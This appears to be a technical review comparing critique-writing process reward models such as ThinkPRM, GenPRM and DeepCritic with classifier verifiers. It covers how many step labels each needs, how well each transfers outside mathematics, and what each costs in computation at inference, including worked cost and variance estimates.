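$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = \bigl[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta\bigr]\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

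The $q(1-q)$ term measures how informative a step is, and it is largest when the step's two outcomes are equally likely. Label noise shrinks this term and adds a part that carries no information. At the 14% error rate found in Math-Shepherd's manual check, the term shrinks to 44% of its original size, and at 25% it disappears. Real Monte Carlo errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes, so it is only a rough guide.

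InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.5 when trained on the best-scoring 10% of solutions and 62.9 when trained on a random 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed 25% of the data to match its full-data result of 65.6. Small differences in these results mean little, since InternVL2.5-8B did slightly worse with a random 10% than with a random 5%.

The method reduces training time but not labelling, because it needs the success rate of every step in advance, which took about 51 million continuations. Like ThinkPRM's figure of 8,000 labels, the 10% figure includes only the data the developer kept.

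More accurate labels can reduce the number of solutions that need labelling. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled each step with both a weak and a strong completer and kept only the labels on which the two agreed. In one of their examples, a solution claims that 133 is 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from this step to a wrong answer, but the strong one corrects the factors and reaches the right answer, so ordinary Monte Carlo labelling would mark the faulty step as correct. *Athena* leaves the step out because the completers disagree.

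On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's 83.4%. Where the two agreed, their labels were 94.1% accurate. If all three figures cover the same steps, the completers agreed on about 70% of them and were both wrong on about 4%. That 4% is close to what independent mistakes would produce, which is why agreement is a good sign that a label is correct.

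The team then trained a classifier, Athena-PRM, on about 5,000 solutions labelled this way. The table shows accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, when each verifier chooses among eight solutions.

| Verifier | Starting model | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | – | 71.6 |
| Outcome model, about 600,000 problems | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.8 |
| 5,000 random samples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 |
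| 5,000 samples with agreed labels | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.1 |
| 5,000 random samples | Outcome model | 73.6 |
| 5,000 samples with agreed labels | Outcome model | 74.8 |
| The same, with wrong steps repeated | Outcome model | 75.2 |
| 300,000 Monte Carlo samples, with wrong steps repeated | Outcome model | 75.5 |

Athena-PRM comes within 0.3 points of a classifier trained on 60 times as many samples, and making its data took about 1/45 of the GPU time. But it started from an outcome model already trained on about 600,000 problems with known answers. Training on random samples also worked fairly well, and using agreed labels instead added only 1.0 to 1.2 points. Best-of-8 accuracy is also a weak test of step labels. On VisualProcessBench, which tests steps directly, Athena-PRM scores 65.9, about the same as the Qwen2.5-VL-7B classifier that Li and colleagues trained on all 565,096 solutions.

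Another approach avoids continuations almost entirely. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step changes a language model's belief in the right answer. For a problem $q$, a step $s_i$, the correct answer $A$ and $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$, the step's reward is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

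In the pencil problem, suppose the faulty subtraction lowers the probability of the answer 7 from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the probability of the answer 8 from 0.1 to 0.4. If 8 is the only wrong answer, the reward is log 0.25 − log 4, or about −2.8. A correct subtraction that doubles the probability of 7 and halves the probability of 8 gets a reward of about 1.4. The team rescales these rewards to values between 0 and 1 and trains a classifier on them.

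The model only has to compute probabilities for a few short answers instead of writing out whole solutions, so the method took 16% of the time and generated 2% of the tokens of Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations. A classifier trained on 80,000 solutions labelled this way averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. In a separate comparison of reward designs, Lee and colleagues report 39.5 for what appears to be the same method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

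Both classifiers use a 4-billion-parameter base model and score well below the PRM800K classifier's 56.5. The method also needs known answers, and like Monte Carlo estimation, it measures progress towards an answer rather than the correctness of a step. A wrong step that makes the right answer seem more likely would get a high reward.

These results narrow the label gap by an unknown amount, because the main comparisons in all three papers are between classifiers or with untrained judges, not with trained PRMs that write critiques. If DiscPRM could match its full score with a well-chosen tenth of PRM800K, ThinkPRM's advantage in step labels would shrink from a factor of 88 to about 9. A tenth is probably optimistic, because Lightman and colleagues had already chosen informative solutions for their labellers, so PRM800K should contain less redundancy than a large Monte Carlo dataset.

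### Three uses for a step label

A developer can use step labels as training targets, to filter generated critiques, or to test the finished verifier. PRM800K's labels were used as training targets for DiscPRM and to filter critiques for ThinkPRM. Testing both verifiers also required the human labels in ProcessBench.

The need for training targets has shrunk the most. A classifier learns from a label only to the extent that its prediction differs from the label. If it already gives a correct step a score of 0.98, another "correct" label changes almost nothing, and most labels are of this kind. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 96.4% of steps are labeled "correct", so a label carries only about 0.22 bits of information on average, even for a model with no mathematical ability. A capable base model can predict many of the labels from the text, which leaves even less to learn. ThinkPRM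 needs no step labels as targets because it learns to predict the words of its critiques.

A filter still needs step labels, but it can tolerate mistakes in them. Suppose a teacher model and a set of labels are each right on 90% of steps and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of steps and are both right on 98.8% of those. For eight-step solutions, 20% of critiques would pass the filter, compared with 43% if the labels were perfect. About 91% of the critiques that pass would have no wrong verdict. Noisy labels therefore mostly make the filter discard more critiques, which a developer can replace by generating more. Khalifa and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo labels for cases where no human labels exist, and GenPRM's consensus filter already works without human labels.

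This tolerance depends on the judge model's errors being independent of errors in the Monte Carlo labels. But judge models tend to mark wrong steps as correct, and Monte Carlo labeling tends to do the same when the completer is strong enough to recover from the error. When both miss the same subtle mistake, a critique that accepts the wrong step enters the training set.

Label errors matter more in testing than in training, because a developer can't make up for wrong test labels by generating more data. If a judge model supplies the labels, a verifier that misses the same errors as the judge will score higher than one that catches them. Test labels therefore have to be more reliable than the verifier and come from an independent source.

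Known final answers can't replace step labels for evaluating a PRM. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often different PRMs find the error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B finds it in about 56% of them, the PRM800K classifier in 33%, and the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels in under 4%. The last two have almost the same best-of-8 averages, 64.9% and 64.3%, so a developer who relied on best-of-8 would hardly notice how much they differ at finding errors.

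Some PRMs may in effect be scoring answers rather than steps. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines how a solution ranks.

Good test labels are also hardest to get where they matter most. Even ProcessBench's expert annotators often disagreed about faulty olympiad solutions, and in *PRO-Step*'s audit two models agreed barely more than chance on steps that contained only reasoning. Developers also have to update their tests as generators improve, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot.

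A new test would take roughly 4,600 expert readings to detect a 5-point difference between two verifiers that each find about half of the errors in solutions with correct answers. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the test needs about 800 solutions that contain an error but reach the correct answer. It needs fewer if the verifiers tend to fail on the same solutions, since the figure of 800 assumes their results are independent. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contain an error, so experts would have to read about 1,540 solutions with correct answers to find 800. The total assumes three annotators per solution and doesn't include replacing solutions on which they can't agree. ThinkPRM's training set, by comparison, contains critiques of at most 1,000 solutions.

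## What more training examples add, in mathematics and beyond

Khalifa and colleagues chose to stop at 1,000 critiques, but a verifier can learn more from a larger set. When they trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 critiques of the same kind, it picked correct answers more often on MATH-500 but got worse on tasks outside mathematics.

### ThinkPRM on 65,000 critiques

The 65,000 critiques are the process-filtered set from all of PRM800K. Khalifa and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-14B on them for one pass and compared them with the versions trained on 1,000 critiques, using best-of-N on MATH-500. Both model sizes were more accurate with the larger set. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results appear only in charts and the test again used 100 problems. The team reports a drop outside mathematics in one sentence, without figures, and attributes it to distribution shift,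 a mismatch between the training data and the new tasks.

The larger version has no real advantage in label efficiency. Its training set contains roughly 520,000 labels, at about eight per critique, and the team used all 712,000 labels in PRM800K to select that set. The larger version also trained for longer. The 14-billion-parameter model made about 4,060 updates instead of 190 at the same batch size, so some of the gain may come from longer training rather than new critiques.

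Narrow data could explain both the gain and the drop. MATH-500 and PRM800K take their problems from the same source, one generator wrote all of PRM800K's solutions, and one teacher wrote all the critiques. The first few hundred critiques probably teach the model the format and to stop at a verdict. Thousands more can teach it what errors in competition mathematics look like and how to check for them, for example by redoing each calculation. That check would catch the faulty subtraction in the pencil problem, but it can miss a physics solution that applies the wrong law with correct algebra, or a program that looks right line by line but fails on an empty input. Nothing in the training set rewards the model for keeping other ways of checking, and 4,060 updates can move it much further from its base model than 190 can.

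### From mathematics to physics and code

The version of ThinkPRM trained on 1,000 critiques did well outside mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues tested it on the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In best-of-N selection, it led DiscPRM by 8 points in physics (about seven questions) and 4.5 points in code (about nine problems).

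As on MATH-500, whether these leads are significant depends on how many wins and losses produced them. In physics, seven wins and no losses would again be significant, but twelve wins and five losses would give a p-value of 0.14. In code, the p-value would be 0.004 for nine wins and no losses, but 0.15 for twenty wins and eleven losses. The physics lead also appears to come from the largest sample, 32 solutions per question, where DiscPRM's accuracy fell sharply.

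Khalifa and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fragile when the domain changes and that PRMs that write critiques are not. But DiscPRM's training on mathematics took about 12,000 updates and ThinkPRM's about 190. ThinkPRM's drop after training on 65,000 critiques suggests that heavy training on mathematics hurts transfer in either format. A DiscPRM trained on only 1,000 solutions might do better in physics than the full version, and the 65,000-critique ThinkPRM might lose its lead. The team trained both models but reports no results for either outside mathematics.

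### A verifier for questions about tables

In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) applied GenPRM's recipe to questions about tables. They sampled eight solutions to each question in the training sets of WTQ and TabFact, two collections based on Wikipedia tables, then labelled and filtered the solutions as Zhao and colleagues had. In a manual check of 50 solutions before filtering and 50 after, the share of correct steps rose from 84% to 94%.

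The team trained R1-Distill-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version on this data. Each verifier chose among eight solutions by average step score. WTQ and TabFact tested the verifiers on kinds of questions seen in training, while CRT and SciTab tested them on new kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 64.9 | 88.5 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
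| Untrained judge, 7B | 59.1 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 58.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 66.1 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained judge, QwQ-32B | 67.9 | 91.5 | 55.5 | 64.6 |
| GenPRM-32B | 68.9 | 92.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 |

GenPRM-7B beats majority voting on the two familiar sets but does worse on the new ones, with 23 fewer correct answers out of 728 questions on CRT and 24 fewer out of 1,224 on SciTab. Tang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned PRMs with code verification are not robust outside their training domain.

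The comparison with untrained judges makes this less clear. GenPRM-7B beats the untrained judge of its size on all four sets, by 7.0 and 4.7 points on the familiar ones and by 3.2 and 2.6 on the new ones. Training on WTQ and TabFact seems to have helped on all four, but less on the new ones. QwQ-32B, which was not trained on tables, also falls short of the majority vote on CRT. CRT draws on Wikipedia too, so it differs from the training sets mainly in the complexity of its questions.

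Part of the trouble is how the step scores are combined into one. An early mistake usually spoils the answer in mathematics, but often does not in table questions. One solution in the study got several poll results wrong but still identified the poll with the larger margin. Tang and colleagues examined 100 solutions from each dataset for this irregular pattern, where a correct step follows a wrong one. They found 14 in WTQ and 19 in TabFact, but 37 in CRT and 50 in SciTab. Averaging over all steps penalises these solutions even when the answer is right.

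Giving more weight to the last steps raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter verifier that uses code by 4.6 points on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab. If that verifier is GenPRM-32B, this weighting makes it more accurate than the majority vote on both. Khalifa and colleagues' method of adding the scores of all solutions with the same answer might also have helped, since it keeps the information in the vote.

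Judgments of single steps were also worse on the new sets. Of the 1,916 steps the team labelled by hand, 71% were correct. GenPRM-7B's accuracy was 91.4% on WTQ and 90.1% on TabFact, but 77.6% on CRT and 84.9% on SciTab. The untrained QwQ-32B also did worse on the new sets, though its accuracy fell less on CRT, to 81.6%. The study didn't test a classifier, so it can't show whether a PRM that writes critiques transfers better than one that doesn't.

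### A few thousand critiques, then reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on more critiques requires a teacher to write them. Reinforcement learning can use plain step labels instead. The verifier writes several critiques of the same solution, and a program rewards each one according to how well its verdicts match the labels. Training then makes the better critiques more likely. In the method that the two systems below use, the advantage of critique $j$ is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

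$$\hat A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose three of four critiques of the pencil solution find the error in step 2 and get a reward of 1, while the fourth accepts every step and gets 0. The advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If all four find the error, all the advantages are zero and the verifier learns nothing from the example. More labels therefore help less as the verifier improves, unless the new examples are harder.

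*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with 4,500 critiques of PRM800K solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised each step, then either checked the step a second way or criticised its own critique, and merged the two texts. The team kept a solution only if the second verdict on every step matched the human label. The kept set contains 27,806 step critiques, and in 1,303 of them the second critique corrected a wrong first verdict.

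After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these critiques, the team used reinforcement learning on either 40,700 PRM800K solutions with human labels or 14,200 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. They kept a Monte Carlo-labelled solution only if more than half of the continuations from each step before the first error succeeded, and all continuations from the error onwards failed.

In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the same two stages to train a verifier for problems with images, starting from the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The verifier writes one analysis of the whole solution and then gives a one-token verdict on each step. The first stage used 1,378 examples with 5,500 step labels, counting only steps where at least 75% or at most 12.5% of the continuations succeeded. The second drew on a pool of 40,000 labelled solutions without critiques.

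The table shows how much each stage added. DeepCritic's scores are averages over the four ProcessBench subsets. VRPRM's are macro F1 on VisualProcessBench, the mean of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps.

| Verifier | First stage | Second stage | Untrained | After first | After second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, human labels | 4,500 critiques | 40,700 solutions | 32.7 | 52.4 | 66.3 |
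| DeepCritic, Monte Carlo labels | the same | 14,200 solutions | 32.7 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| VRPRM | 1,378 critiques | 40,000 solutions | 42.5 | 66.8 | 69.2 |

After its first training stage, on critiques, DeepCritic scores below the PRM800K classifier, which gets 57.0 in Yang and colleagues' tests. It overtakes the classifier only after a second stage, which uses 40,700 solutions. If these have about six step labels each, as in the first stage, that adds some 250,000 labels. DeepCritic's best version therefore used perhaps 40% as many labels as the classifier, a much smaller reduction than the factor of 88 between ThinkPRM and DiscPRM.

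The base model explains much of the difference. DeepCritic starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length. Yang and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-7B without training it as a judge, and it averages 61.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as DeepCritic after training on 4,500 critiques and 14,200 labelled solutions. R1-Distill-7B is also the base model for GenPRM-7B, but the GenPRM experiments did not include this baseline. GenPRM-7B scores 75.2 with one critique per step, so its 23,000 training examples seem to have added about 14 points. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different prompts.

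VRPRM gained 24 points in its first stage and only 2.4 in the second. A good deal of the first gain probably came from fixing the output format. The untrained model had not learned to judge each step with a single token, as it was required to do, and a verifier that marks every step correct can score almost 42.5. The second stage may also have used less data than its name suggests. It ran for 600 training steps with 32 solutions each, for a total of 19,200, which is less than half of the pool.

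In VRPRM, the training method mattered more than the number of extra labels. When Chen and colleagues continued ordinary fine-tuning on the same pool instead of using reinforcement learning, the score fell from 66.8 to 61.2. This is probably because the extra examples contain verdicts without any analysis, so fine-tuning on them weakens the link between the model's analysis and its verdict. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing its own analyses, and training favours those that lead to correct verdicts.

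The two systems reward different things. Yang and colleagues give 1 if the verifier names the first wrong step and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues give partial credit, mainly through

$$R_{\text{step}} = 0.85\,\min(F, C) + 0.15\,C,$$

where $F$ is the macro F1 over the steps of one solution and $C$ is 1 if the verifier gives exactly one verdict per step, and less otherwise. Suppose the labels for the pencil solution are correct, wrong, wrong. A verifier that rejects only step 2 and one that rejects only step 3 both have an $F$ of 0.67 and a reward of 0.72. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the first would get 1 and the second 0. That rule matches the ProcessBench task, while partial credit suits VisualProcessBench, which scores every step.

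VRPRM's main comparison is with VisualPRM-8B, a classifier that was trained on 400,000 examples and scores 62.2. With 5,500 labels, VRPRM scores 61.6 after its first stage even when it judges all the steps in one pass without writing an analysis. This near match is probably due to its newer base model and cleaner labels. Writing the analysis adds 5.1 points. Athena-PRM, also a classifier, scores 65.9 on the same test, 0.9 points less than VRPRM with the analysis after its first stage.

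### 2.5 million examples for many tasks

Broader data might avoid the loss outside mathematics. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million examples covering five tasks: comparing two responses, finding errors in steps, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a response from 1 to 5. The subjects include mathematics, code, safety and the use of software tools. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. They made the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls and by grading sampled answers against known ones.

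The training method resembles process filtering, except that the model learns from its own critiques. The model writes four critiques for each example, and a program keeps one at random from those with the correct judgment, or drops the example if there are none. The model is fine-tuned on the critiques that remain, and the improved model then writes critiques for the next batch. FARE-8B, the smaller model, trained on batches of 50,000 examples, and FARE-20B, the larger, on batches of 250,000. To strengthen the training signal from the judgments, the team removed the critique from 40% of FARE-8B's examples and 60% of FARE-20B's.

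FARE-20B scores 84.4 on ProcessBench, up from 73.9 for its starting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. That is slightly higher than GenPRM-32B with eight critiques per step and about level with GPT-5, which scores 84.6 as an untrained judge. However, gpt-oss-20B ran at its low reasoning setting, and a higher setting might have closed part of the gap without training.

FARE-8B improved from 38.3 to 63.5 but is still far behind the best classifiers of similar size, such as ActPRM-7B at 76.0. This is despite FARE's training data including the dataset behind ActPRM-7B, as one of its only two sources of step labels. FARE-8B gains nothing from its critiques on this test, scoring 63.7 when it skips them. FARE-20B drops to 73.3 when it skips both the critique and the reasoning before it. This difference fits the earlier results from GenPRM and *ScalePRM*, because FARE-20B started from a reasoning model,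 gpt-oss-20B, and FARE-8B did not.

These results don't show how many examples a verifier needs. Xu and colleagues tested the effects of the share of examples without critiques and the order of examples within a batch. For FARE-8B, putting the easier examples first raised the ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0. They plotted results against the amount of training data only for comparisons of two responses. As training went on, FARE-8B more often chose the same response after the two were swapped, with average consistency rising from 72.6% to 82.3%. They could have plotted ProcessBench scores the same way, using the models saved between batches.

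All of the step-level data is mathematical, so the project does not test step-level judgment in other domains. Its evidence on new domains comes from comparisons of whole responses. On a test of how well a model judges software test cases, FARE-20B beats gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points, and further training on 15,000 pairs of programs added another 10.5 points. Those pairs added nearly as much as the 2.5 million varied examples used to train FARE-20B, though that broad training may have made the pairs more effective.

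### The missing learning curve

A direct test of data efficiency, with both kinds of PRM trained from one base model on the same labels, could also show whether a small set of critiques is enough. It would have to include much larger sets and at least one domain besides mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues have measured some of the points on this learning curve:

| Verifier and training set | ProcessBench | Best-of-N on MATH-500 | Physics and code |
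|---|---|---|---|
| DiscPRM, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 solutions | measured | – | – |
| DiscPRM, 98,000 solutions | measured | measured | measured |
| ThinkPRM, 500 critiques | measured | – | – |
| ThinkPRM, 1,000 critiques | measured | measured | measured |
| ThinkPRM, 65,000 critiques | – | measured | a drop, no figures |

There are no results for ThinkPRM trained on between 1,000 and 65,000 critiques, and its largest version has no ProcessBench score. It is unclear whether 5,000 critiques would give most of the gain on MATH-500 or all 65,000 are needed, and at what training set size performance outside mathematics starts to fall. For DiscPRM, the classifier, the most useful missing results are physics and code scores after training on small sets. These would show whether its poor transfer comes from its format or from too much training on mathematics.

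The ThinkPRM half of the curve would be easy to complete because the 65,000 critiques already exist. At the speed of the original run, training the 14-billion-parameter model for one pass over 4,000 critiques and another over 16,000 would take about ten hours in total on one A100. Step labels for a second domain are harder to find, but Tang and colleagues' 1,916 hand-labelled table steps could be used for a first test.

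## The cost of writing critiques at inference

ThinkPRM needs fewer step labels for training than DiscPRM but more computation each time it judges a solution. DiscPRM reads the solution in one pass, while ThinkPRM also writes a critique, usually of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and argue that the better performance justifies it. However, their best-of-N and beam search comparisons use the same number of solutions or beams for both verifiers and don't count the computation needed to write the critiques.

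### Computation per verdict

A common estimate of the computation a language model needs is

$$C \approx 2PT,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, whether the model is reading or writing. The estimate ignores the attention mechanism, whose cost grows faster than the length of the text.

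Suppose a verifier with 14 billion parameters judges a 500-token solution. A classifier only reads the solution, while a critic also writes 3,000 tokens:

$$C_{\text{classifier}} = 2 \times 14\times10^{9} \times 500 = 1.4\times10^{13}$$

$$C_{\text{critic}} = 2 \times 14\times10^{9} \times 3{,}500 = 9.8\times10^{13}$$

A critic that writes a 3,000-token critique needs seven times as much computation as a classifier of the same size. The ratio would be 3 for a 1,000-token critique and 11 for a 5,000-token one. With the computation used for the 3,000-token critique, the developer could instead run a classifier with 98 billion parameters.

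The same arithmetic applies to the claim that GenPRM-7B beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which depends on eight critiques of each step. On a 500-token solution with eight steps, GenPRM-7B would match the larger model's compute only if it wrote about 73 tokens per critique. That leaves very little room for an analysis and a Python script, so the smaller model almost certainly uses more compute.

Beam search widens the gap, because ThinkPRM writes a new critique for every partial solution. With 16 beams, four candidate steps per beam and up to 20 steps, it judges as many as 1,280 partial solutions per problem. At 1,000 tokens per critique, ThinkPRM-1.5B would write 1.28 million tokens. If a step averages 25 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter generator would write only 32,000, so the verifier would use about 20 times as much computation as the generator. A classifier that caches its computation for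 earlier steps would process only the 32,000 new tokens.

Writing a critique can increase waiting time by much more than it increases computation. A classifier processes all the tokens of a solution at once, but a critic writes its tokens one at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's parameters from memory for each one. Suppose a GPU performs 400 trillion operations and reads 3 trillion bytes per second. The classifier finishes in about 0.035 seconds. The critic's 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 28 billion bytes, so writing 3,000 tokens takes about 28 seconds, or 800 times as long. Writing many critiques in parallel reduces the difference, because the GPU can use each read of the parameters for all of them.

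### Critics and classifiers on the same budget

A developer could also spend the computation on more solutions and take a majority vote, which needs no verifier and no labels. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two options using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to solve problems and, after fine-tuning, to write critiques. If a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each cost as much as

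$$S(1 + \lambda V)$$

solutions without critiques. The team set $\lambda$ to 2, so four solutions with 32 critiques each cost as much as 260 solutions.

On 128 MATH problems, the critic with 32 critiques per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When the computation for writing critiques is included, the critic needed 8 times the computation to match majority voting and 128 times to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. Critiques helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. This critic did not start from a reasoning model, but Singhi and colleagues report the same pattern with QwQ-32B, which is one.

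Majority voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same. It also can't locate a wrong step or evaluate a proof.

A classifier can improve on the vote with little extra compute. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (October 2025), Montgomery, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier to give each finished solution one score. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the solutions, and the team tried several ways of choosing among 32 of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method.

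| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest classifier score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the classifier does worse than the majority vote on three of the four tests. Combining its scores with the vote beats both on all four. The method in the last row gives each answer $a$ the value

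$$\bar r_a - 0.5\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the solutions with that answer, $n_a$ is their number and $N$ is the total number of solutions. Suppose seven solutions to the pencil problem answer 7, with an average score of 0.70, and one answers 8, with a score of 0.95. Choosing the highest score returns 8. With the penalty, 7 gets a value of 0.57 and 8 gets 0.43, so the method returns 7.

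Montgomery and colleagues then compared this classifier with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter critic built on the same model that wrote the solutions. As with the classifier, they combined Heimdall's scores with the vote. Scoring 32 solutions with the classifier added 2% to the computation needed to generate them, while having Heimdall write one critique of each solution added about 155%. On one H100 GPU, the classifier scored the 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, and Heimdall took 57 minutes to write two critiques of each.

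Because of this difference, the same budget covers many more solutions with the classifier. The next table shows the classifier's lead on AIME 2025. The solution counts are estimates based on the study's cost figures, assuming two Heimdall critiques per solution.

| Total budget per problem | Solutions with the classifier | Solutions with Heimdall | Classifier's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
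| $5\times10^{15}$ operations | 8 | 2 | 6.1 |
| $1\times10^{16}$ operations | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations | 34 | 9 | none |
| 13.8 minutes | 17 | 2 | 15.3 |
| 15.7 minutes | 20 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 minutes | 30 | 7 | none |

Above $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations or 22.5 minutes, Heimdall does better, because more solutions add little by then. The largest lead, 15.3 points, occurs at a budget that allows Heimdall only about two solutions. The leads of 2.5 and 2.8 points each amount to less than one of the 30 AIME problems.

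The comparison also confounds the type of verifier with its size. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the classifier, which explains most of the 76-fold difference in computation for a single critique. At equal size, the critic would need about three or four times as much computation as the classifier. A small critic such as ThinkPRM-1.5B might overtake the classifier at a much lower budget, but the study did not include one.

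The classifier was trained without step labels. Its training set has 11,420 groups of up to ten solutions, or as many as 114,000 in total, and a program marked each final answer as right or wrong. These labels were enough for the classifier to improve on majority voting when choosing among finished solutions. The study does not test whether they are enough to find a wrong step.

### What extra critiques buy

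A critic can be more accurate if it writes several critiques and averages their scores. In beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, averaging four critiques raised ThinkPRM-1.5B's accuracy by more than 5 points. In best-of-N, four critiques also helped ThinkPRM-14B, but eight did about as well as four.

One likely reason is that critiques of the same solution tend to make the same mistakes. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ scores has variance

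$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four critiques reduce the variance by 38% and eight by 44%. The second four critiques take as much compute as the first four but add only 6 percentage points to the reduction. Adding more critiques could never reduce the variance by more than half.

The alternative is to make the model recheck its own critique. Khalifa and colleagues added phrases such as "Let me double check" to prompt further rounds, up to four in total. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, ThinkPRM-14B continued to do well as the critiques got longer, while the untrained judge got worse after 16,000 tokens. With the same token budget, ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher than the judge. It also scored 15 points higher than DiscPRM in this test, but on a 500-token solution, 16,000 tokens of critique bring the computation to 33 times DiscPRM's.

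With the same token budget in best-of-N, averaging separate critiques did about as well as rechecking, or slightly better. Averaging also has a practical advantage because a GPU can generate the critiques in parallel.

Writing eight critiques per step instead of one raises GenPRM-7B's ProcessBench score from 75.2 to 80.5. The improvement comes mostly from harder problems, with a gain of 7.0 points on Omni-MATH and 2.3 on GSM8K. GenPRM-7B with eight critiques also beats GenPRM-32B with one, which scores 77.6. If the two models' critiques are equally long, GenPRM-7B uses about 1.75 times as much computation as GenPRM-32B in this comparison.

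These gains require no additional labels, so they don't measure label efficiency. Zhao and colleagues also tested all eight labelling rules with eight critiques per step, and every version of GenPRM-7B gained between 4.8 and 6.7 points. The worst version then scored 78.5, more than the best version did with one critique, so extra computation made up for less accurate labels. GenPRM-7B's score with one critique is therefore the fairest measure of what its labels and critiques achieve. With eight critiques, GenPRM-7B leads Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 7 points, but 5.3 of those points come from computation that the classifier did not get.

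### When the label savings run out

If a critic and a classifier are equally accurate, the choice between them comes down to cost. Let $S$ be the money saved on labels, and let $c_{\text{critic}}$ and $c_{\text{classifier}}$ be the costs of judging one solution. The two cost the same overall after

$$n^* = \frac{S}{c_{\text{critic}} - c_{\text{classifier}}}$$

solutions. Below that number the critic is cheaper, and above it the classifier is.

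At a made-up price of 40 cents per million tokens written, a 3,000-token critique from a 14-billion-parameter verifier costs 0.12 cents. This is the critic's extra cost per solution, because the critic and the classifier read the same solution. The critic needs 8,000 step labels, 704,000 fewer than the classifier's 712,000.

The money this saves depends on where the labels would have come from. Suppose a human label costs 50 cents, and a Monte Carlo label takes eight 300-token continuations from a smaller model at 20 cents per million tokens. Suppose also that a label from the contrastive method of Lee and colleagues costs 16% as much as a Monte Carlo label, in line with its running time.

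| Source of the classifier's labels | Saved by using the critic (dollars) | Break-even point (solutions judged) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 352,000 | 293 million |
| Monte Carlo estimates | 338 | 282,000 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 54 | 45,000 |
| An existing public dataset | 0 | 0 |

A developer who judges 5,000 solutions pays an extra 6 dollars for critiques. The critic is then cheaper unless the labels already exist. Reinforcement learning uses a verifier far more often. A run with 1,000 updates, 256 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem produces 4.1 million attempts. Critiquing all of them would cost about 4,900 dollars extra. That is over 14 times the cost of the Monte Carlo labels, but about 72 such runs would be needed to use up the saving on human labels.

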